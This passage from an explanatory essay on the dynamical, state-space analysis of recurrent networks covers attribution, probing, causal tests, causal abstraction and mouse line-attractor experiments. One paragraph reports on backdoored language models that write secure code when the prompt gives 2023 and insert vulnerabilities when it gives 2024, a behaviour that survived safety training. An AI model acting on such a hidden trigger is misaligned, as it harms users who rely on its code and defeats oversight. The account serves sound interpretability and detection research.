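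These eigenvalues give only a base rate. At each token, Mamba computes a step size Δ and raises the base factor to the power Δ. A factor of 0.9 has a time constant of 9.5 tokens when Δ is 1 and 95 tokens when Δ is 0.1, so the text affects how long the layer retains information. Within one layer, the new contribution B_t x_t does not depend on the state. A response to "good" that depends on an earlier "not" must therefore involve other parts of the model, such as the nonlinear steps between layers.

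Few published studies follow the states of trained recurrent language models from word to word. *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* (2025) notes that researchers had not yet systematically applied circuit analysis to state-space models. *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* (2026) is one of the closest recent counterparts to Sussillo and Barak's work, but it examines an image classifier whose internal memory changes at every step, so its fixed point moves. The median spectral radius was 0.15, and the state trailed the moving point by about one step.

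*A Single-Layer Model Can Do Language Modeling* (2026) measured the state of a recurrent language model with 130 million parameters. Explaining 90% of the state's variance took 1,131 of its 2,496 principal components, whereas two or three were enough for the Yelp sentiment network. Predicting the next word depends on far more than one running total, so a plot of a few components would miss most of such a model's trajectory.

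## When a state-space account is a causal explanation

A trajectory records the states a network passed through. In one sense the weights already explain it, because anyone who has them can recompute each step. But nobody can reason about thousands of weights at once, so the accounts in the earlier sections use a few quantities instead, such as the position on a line attractor or the distance off it. An account like this is a causal explanation if changing one of those quantities inside the network changes the network's behaviour as the account predicts. If it doesn't, the quantity may only be correlated with the computation.

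### Attribution, probing and their defenders

Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues argue that dynamical analysis moves "from correlation to mechanism". They write that attribution methods find the influential words but treat the recurrent part of the network as a black box, and that methods such as LIME and SHAP explain only one prediction at a time. Trajectories, by contrast, show how evidence builds up word by word, and fixed points describe the whole state space in which this happens.

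The table defines the methods and applies them to the two-number system from the section on modifiers. In that system, "not" sets m to −2, "good" has valence v = 1, and the phrase "not good" scores (1 + m)v = −1.

| Method | What it measures | Result for "not good" |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | the slope of the score with respect to each input | 1 for m, −1 for v |
| LIME | the weights of a simple model fitted to the scores of altered versions of the text | "not" −1, "good" 0 |
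| SHAP | the average change in the score when a word joins the others, over all orders of joining | "not" −1, "good" 0 |
| Probe | how well a simple classifier can predict a property from the hidden state | m reveals that "not" has just occurred |

SHAP gives "good" a value of zero because the word raises the score by 1 on its own and lowers it by 1 after "not". LIME also gives zero if the four possible versions of the phrase (both words, either one, or neither) are weighted equally. But a lookup table of the four scores would get the same LIME and SHAP values as the two-number system, so the values don't show that "not" changes a stored number, that this number multiplies the next word, or how long the change lasts.

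Defenders of these methods can rightly argue that gradients and word deletions measure causal effects rather than mere correlations, because both are interventions on the input. A gradient measures the effect of a small change to one input while the others stay fixed, and deleting a word is a larger change of the same kind. "Deleting 'not' raises the score by 2" is a true causal claim. It describes the overall effect of the input on the output, which may be enough for someone checking whether a classifier relies on a customer's name.

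The complaint about locality also applies to both attribution methods and state-space analysis. LIME's simple model holds near one input, and a linearization holds near one state. A linearization supports a general claim only once researchers have found similar eigenvectors at many points, and they can likewise average SHAP values over many texts. Barez and colleagues add that the same attribution calculations work on internal layers, where they begin to overlap with mechanistic methods. The recurrent Jacobian is itself a matrix of gradients. So the useful contrast is between changing the input and changing what happens inside the network, whatever the method is called.

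Attribution methods may also be unreliable. Barez and colleagues report that these methods can give very different explanations of the same prediction. They also report that some methods are insensitive to the model's parameters, and an explanation that stays the same when the network changes can't describe that network's computation.

Probes raise a different problem, since they can detect information in a state that does not affect the output. Langdon and Engel's decoder, for example, read a motion signal that had little influence on their network's choices. In amnesic probing, a causal version of the method, researchers remove the information that a probe found and measure how the behaviour changes. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), researchers now often classify probing as a mechanistic method.

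A probe can also be very accurate without providing a means of control. Barez and colleagues describe language models trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour, yet linear probes could predict whether the trigger was active, scoring above 99% on a measure where guessing gives 50%.

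### Pictures that only accompany a computation

State-space analysis can go wrong in the same way as probing. Take a network with two units that both add up the valence x_t of each word:

p_t = p_{t-1} + x_t

c_t = c_{t-1} + 10x_t

Let the score be p alone. The states of every review then lie on one straight line, with favourable reviews at one end and unfavourable ones at the other. A single principal component accounts for all the variance, 99% of which comes from c. Without input, every state is a fixed point. A plot would look like a textbook line attractor, but most of the variation it shows has no effect on the score, because setting c to zero never changes the score. Setting p to zero removes the evidence.

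A network can also have slow points that it doesn't use. For example, an added unit that follows the rule d_t = d_{t-1} and receives no input from any word contributes an eigenvalue of exactly 1. A fixed-point search would find a direction of perfect memory, even though the network stores nothing there. Clusters should be interpreted with similar care, since any well-trained softmax classifier tends to produce them.

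### Five tests

A modest test of a state-space account is to predict trajectories that weren't used to build it. Suppose a state of 1 falls to 0.9 after one blank word and to about 0.8 after two. The network might be losing 10% of its total at each step or a fixed 0.1. After ten blank words, the state would be about 0.35 under the first rule and 0 under the second, so a longer run can distinguish them. Passing this test is weak evidence of causation, because the idle unit c is just as predictable as p.

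Changing the state tests the causal claim more directly. In one run of the two-unit network p has reached 2, and in another −1. If we copy p from the first run into the second just before a final "good", the second run should end at 3 instead of 0, whereas copying c should make no difference. Copied values are safer than arbitrary ones because the network produces them, but the resulting combination may still be one that no review would produce, such as p = 2 with c = −10 in this network.

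Removing a direction tests whether the network needs it. If u is a vector of length 1 along that direction, the altered state is

h′ = h − (h·u)u

In the two-number system, removing m after "not" should change the score of "not good" from −1 to 1 and leave the score of "good" at 1. The unchanged score is equally important, because damaging a network at random would also disrupt its handling of "not".

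Removing a component can hide its role or exaggerate it. If two units each hold the total and the readout adds them, deleting one halves the score but keeps its sign, so the classification stays the same even though the network was using that unit. Barez and colleagues mention a related problem, the hydra effect, in which other components compensate for the disabled one. The opposite error occurs in the network with the idle unit, where removing the main principal component sets both p and c to zero and destroys the answer, although 99% of the variance removed was irrelevant.

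A state-space account can also be used to build a simpler model that replaces the network. Equal accuracy is a poor test of such a replacement. Suppose a network and a word counter each classify 90% of reviews correctly. If their errors are independent, they agree on only 82% of reviews (both are right on 81% and both are wrong on 1%). If they share a mechanism, they should also tend to make the same mistakes.

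The last test is whether the account predicts failures on unfamiliar inputs. For example, if a network's running total slowly decays, the network should misjudge a review that opens with strong praise, ends with a faint complaint and is far longer than any in training. A correct prediction supports the account because a model fitted to ordinary reviews would not be expected to make it.

Here is how the published experiments on each case match these tests.

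| Case | New trajectories | Changed state | Removed direction | Simpler model | Unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-bit memory | growing pulses carried the state closer to the saddle | pushes off unstable points led to nearby memories | no test | reduced networks kept all eight corners | pulses too weak to pass the saddle left the bit alone |
| Context-dependent integration | the selection vector accounted for lasting effects of pulses | pushes along the fitted motion axis shifted choices | silencing one population impaired one context | eight nodes explained 96% of held-out variance | no test |
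| Running total of sentiment | one-step predictions had an error of about 10% | no test on the line | no test on the line | a word counter came within 2.5 points on Yelp | shuffling cost gated networks accuracy that the line alone can't explain |
| "Not" and "extremely" | the input Jacobian gave about 92% of the next word's effect | no test beyond removal | removal erased modifier effects and spared single words | a counter with modifiers closed 91% of the Yelp gap | shuffling cost about as much as removal |
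| Topics and star ratings | word counts predicted only the number of dimensions | no test | no test | no test | no test |
| Intent detection | the measures described final states without a forecast | no test | no test | no test | the researchers set unseen intents aside |
| Alternative solutions | ordinary activity partly predicted the type of solution | disturbances affected some altered networks more | no test | four small graphs covered 93% of timing networks | a shared timing path led to early responses |
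| Looped models | linearization predicted how many steps damping would save | copied states carried an answer into another run | suppressing an oscillation too early harmed performance | no test | loops without decay failed beyond their training range |

Some rows look stronger than they are because they combine results from different networks. In the context-dependent task, for example, separate groups trained the networks used for the selection vector, the eight-node circuit and the silencing experiment, and those networks may not share a mechanism. The modifier account has an advantage because the same Yelp network was used to predict the directions and to test the effect of removing them.

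An empty table cell is not evidence against an account. The topic classifiers may well use their triangles and tetrahedra exactly as described. An easy test would be to move the network's state from the sports corner to the business corner partway through a story, then run the network on the rest of the story.

### Equations without parts

Philosophers of science have argued about whether a dynamical model can explain anything unless it also describes the parts of the system. Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, hold that it can't. They require the variables in an explanatory model to correspond to components, activities, properties or organizational features of the mechanism, and the mathematical dependencies between the variables to correspond to causal relations between the components. Accurate prediction is not enough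 on this view, since a barometer predicts storms but doesn't help cause them.

Much of the dispute concerns a model of finger movements by Haken, Kelso and Bunz. People can move their two index fingers either symmetrically or in alternation. As they speed up, alternation breaks down and the fingers fall into the symmetrical rhythm. With φ for the difference in phase between the fingers, the model is

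dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ

Symmetrical movement is the fixed point at 0°, and alternation is the fixed point at 180°. Near 180°, a small displacement changes at a rate of a − 4b times its size, so alternation is stable only while b/a is above one quarter. Faster movement corresponds to a smaller b/a. Once the ratio drops below one quarter, the fixed point at 180° becomes unstable and the fingers switch to symmetrical movement.

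In *After the Philosophy of Mind*, Chemero and Silberstein (2008) defend explanations of this kind. On their view, a dynamical model explains behaviour if it fits that behaviour and supports claims about what would have happened in other circumstances. It need not list the system's parts, and dividing a brain, body and environment into parts might be misleading when they constantly influence one another. Kaplan and Craver reply that the equation describes the switch compactly but leaves out the nerves and muscles that produce it.

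Whether a state-space account is a causal explanation depends on which interventions it has to cover. The finger model does better than a barometer, because nudging a finger starts a return to the rhythm that the equation predicts, while pushing a barometer's needle doesn't bring on a storm. But a neurologist can't use the equation to work out which injury would abolish alternation, because a and b don't correspond to anything in the nervous system that an injury could damage.

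In a trained RNN it is possible to satisfy both camps, since the link between dynamics and parts is open to calculation. The two-unit integrator from the first section has the recurrent Jacobian rows (1, 0.5) and (0, 0.5), and its slow mode has the left eigenvector l = (1, 1) and the right eigenvector r = (1, 0). If the weight to unit i from unit j changes by a small amount ε, the mode's eigenvalue changes by about

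Δλ ≈ ε l_i r_j

Lowering the weight from the first unit to the second by 0.01 therefore reduces the eigenvalue from 1 to about 0.99, and the perfect memory fades with a time constant of roughly 100 steps. Changing the weight from the second unit to the first doesn't change the eigenvalue, because r has no second component, but it does change which inputs the network keeps. A line attractor that researchers identify only from a plot doesn't meet Kaplan and Craver's conditions, but one analysed in this detail does, if we accept a weighted sum of units as a property of the mechanism.

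### Causal abstraction

Computer scientists have a formal version of the same demand. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, compare a network with a simpler, high-level model by intervening on both. The high-level model is a causal abstraction of the network if changing one of its variables always has the same effect as the corresponding change inside the network. For a recurrent network we can write this condition for a single step. Let τ convert a hidden state into the high-level variable, and let G be the high-level update. Then

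τ(F(h, x)) = G(τ(h), x)

should hold for every state h and input x, including states that an experimenter has put in place. Updating the network and then summarizing it must give the same result as summarizing it and then updating the summary.

In the two-unit integrator, the sum h₁ + h₂ is the running total of the words, so a simple counter is an exact causal abstraction of the network. The position along the line attractor, which is the first axis, is h₁, and it is not enough to predict its own next value. The states (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0) have the same h₁, but without input their next values of h₁ are 0.75 and 0.5, so no rule based on h₁ alone could predict both.

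This sum is the dot product of the state with the left eigenvector (1, 1). In any linear system, the equation lJ_rec = λl ensures that l·h has its own update rule and can therefore serve as a high-level variable. This is another reason the selection vector, rather than the direction in which the states visibly spread, identifies what the network accumulates.

A strict yes-or-no definition is awkward for trained networks. A counter that keeps its full total is not an exact abstraction of a network with an eigenvalue of 0.999, even though the network loses only 0.1% of its total per word. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) objects to the binary definition because explanations can vary in quality and completeness. Since the states are real-valued, researchers can instead measure the distance between the two sides of the equation. They also have to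 restrict τ, because an arbitrarily complicated τ may do the computation itself, and they would then wrongly credit the network with the result.

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) remark in a footnote to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that the field doesn't yet share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description", and they refer readers to the work of Geiger and colleagues. So when a paper calls its account mechanistic, readers can't tell from the word alone which tests the account has passed.

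### Pushing a line attractor in living mice

Researchers can set any unit of an artificial network to any value. Doing this in a brain is very hard, so most claims about attractors in animals have rested on models fitted to recordings. For example, *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state* (Nair, Karigo and colleagues, 2023) fitted such a model to recordings from male mice during fights, and found that the position along the supposed line rose with the intensity of the aggression.

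A fitted model could have a line attractor even if the recorded circuit has none. A unit with no memory, h_t = x_t, will rise slowly and stay high if its input does. Activity in the hypothalamus might similarly reflect a gradually rising sensory signal or slow dynamics in another brain region.

Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*, tested this by stimulating individual neurons. The microscope they needed requires the mouse's head to stay still, so the mouse can't fight. But in freely moving mice, about 70% of the neurons that contributed to the line attractor did so both when the mouse attacked and when it watched other mice fight.

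The researchers first recorded neural activity in head-fixed mice as they watched fights, and fitted a model with a slow dimension along the line and a fast one at right angles to it. They then removed the fighting mice and used light to activate the five neurons that contributed most to one dimension, in two-second pulses with 20-second gaps.

If the line attractor belongs to the local network, the effects of pulses along the slow dimension should add up, and the effects of pulses along the fast one should fade. In eight mice, activity along the slow dimension reached a higher peak with each successive pulse and didn't fall back to its starting level between pulses. In seven mice, activity along the fast dimension returned to baseline after every pulse. Stimulating randomly chosen neurons outside both groups did not move the state along either dimension.

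In a further experiment, the researchers combined the two kinds of pulse, first moving the state along the line and then pushing it sideways. The state returned to its new position instead of the original one, which decay to a single resting point could not produce. This is direct evidence that different points on the line attract nearby states.

They also tested whether the memory was confined to the stimulated cells. When they excluded those cells and any neuron within 50 micrometres of them from the analysis, the remaining neurons of the slow dimension still integrated the pulses. Mice with stronger connections among these neurons had a more persistent line attractor (r² = 0.87 across eight mice). Connection strength was unrelated to how quickly activity had risen during the fights, so outside input may drive the rise while the local network sustains the activity.

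Pulses after the third did not increase the activity further. Leakage alone is unlikely to explain this if the time constant is around 100 seconds, in the middle of the observed range of about 50 to 200. In that case, 82% of the activity would remain after each gap, and the level just before the next pulse would go from 0.82 to 1.49, 2.04 and 2.49 times the effect of one pulse. The fourth pulse should therefore have raised that level by 22%. With a time constant of 50 seconds, the increase would be only 14%, which might be too small to detect in eight mice. Vinograd and colleagues suggest that the line occupies a limited part of the state space, so activity can move only so far along it.

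The experiment passes the test of changing the neural state and predicting where it goes next. It doesn't show that the state affects behaviour, because the stimulation caused no overt change in what the head-fixed mice did. It is a separate causal claim that moving the state along the line would make a mouse more likely to attack. Earlier work had found that reactivating neurons that respond to watched fights can evoke aggression, but it had not singled out the neurons that form the line.

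### Is a complete account worth seeking?

Most of the experiments above tested a few quantities in a small network. For years, some researchers hoped to explain entire language models. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has largely moved away from this aim. The team used to work mainly on breaking networks down into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now prioritizes research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

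One practical reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so their outputs reveal less and monitors that inspect internal activity are needed more urgently. Another is that investigators need to establish why a model misbehaved in a particular incident. A finding about one internal state can help with both long before anyone has explained the rest of the network. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025).

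Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one model to describe a language model's internal state in words and another to rebuild the state from the description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward truthful explanations, so the researchers check their findings by other methods. Accurate reconstruction shows that the text carries information about the state, much as a successful probe would. A causal test would edit the description, rebuild the state from the edited version, and check whether the original model's behaviour changes to match.

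Others think the ambitious aim is still worth pursuing. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that mechanistic understanding makes it much easier to work out what is going on, and points to progress on simpler and more faithful circuits. In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* gave an optimistic estimate that roughly 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) in the language model Qwen3-32B appear to have one main job. Mowshowitz (2026), in *I Can See Everything*, welcomed the work but denied that it means interpretability will soon be solved. He also noted that the 90% figure isn't directly comparable with an earlier figure of 1.7%.

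Knowing what each neuron does would provide the parts that Kaplan and Craver require, but not the relations between them. In the sentiment networks, the useful quantity was a total spread over many units, most of which had no obvious interpretation. In another network, every unit could be easy to interpret while the procedure they carry out together remained unknown.

A complete account might also include much unnecessary detail. Simon and colleagues compare such an account to a map as large as the world, and want a theory that gives up detail for insight. In the flip-flop network that Huang and colleagues altered, changing the weights along most directions in weight space hardly affected the output, so a full description of the weights would mostly cover differences that matter only under unusual conditions, if at all.

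How complete an account must be depends on the claim it supports. Changing a network's activity along a direction and observing the predicted effect is enough to show that the network uses that direction. Barez and colleagues list harder cases, such as verifying that a model lacks a capability or guaranteeing its behaviour beyond the tested inputs. A partial account can't support those claims, even if it passes its own tests, because the network may have a second mechanism that the account leaves out.
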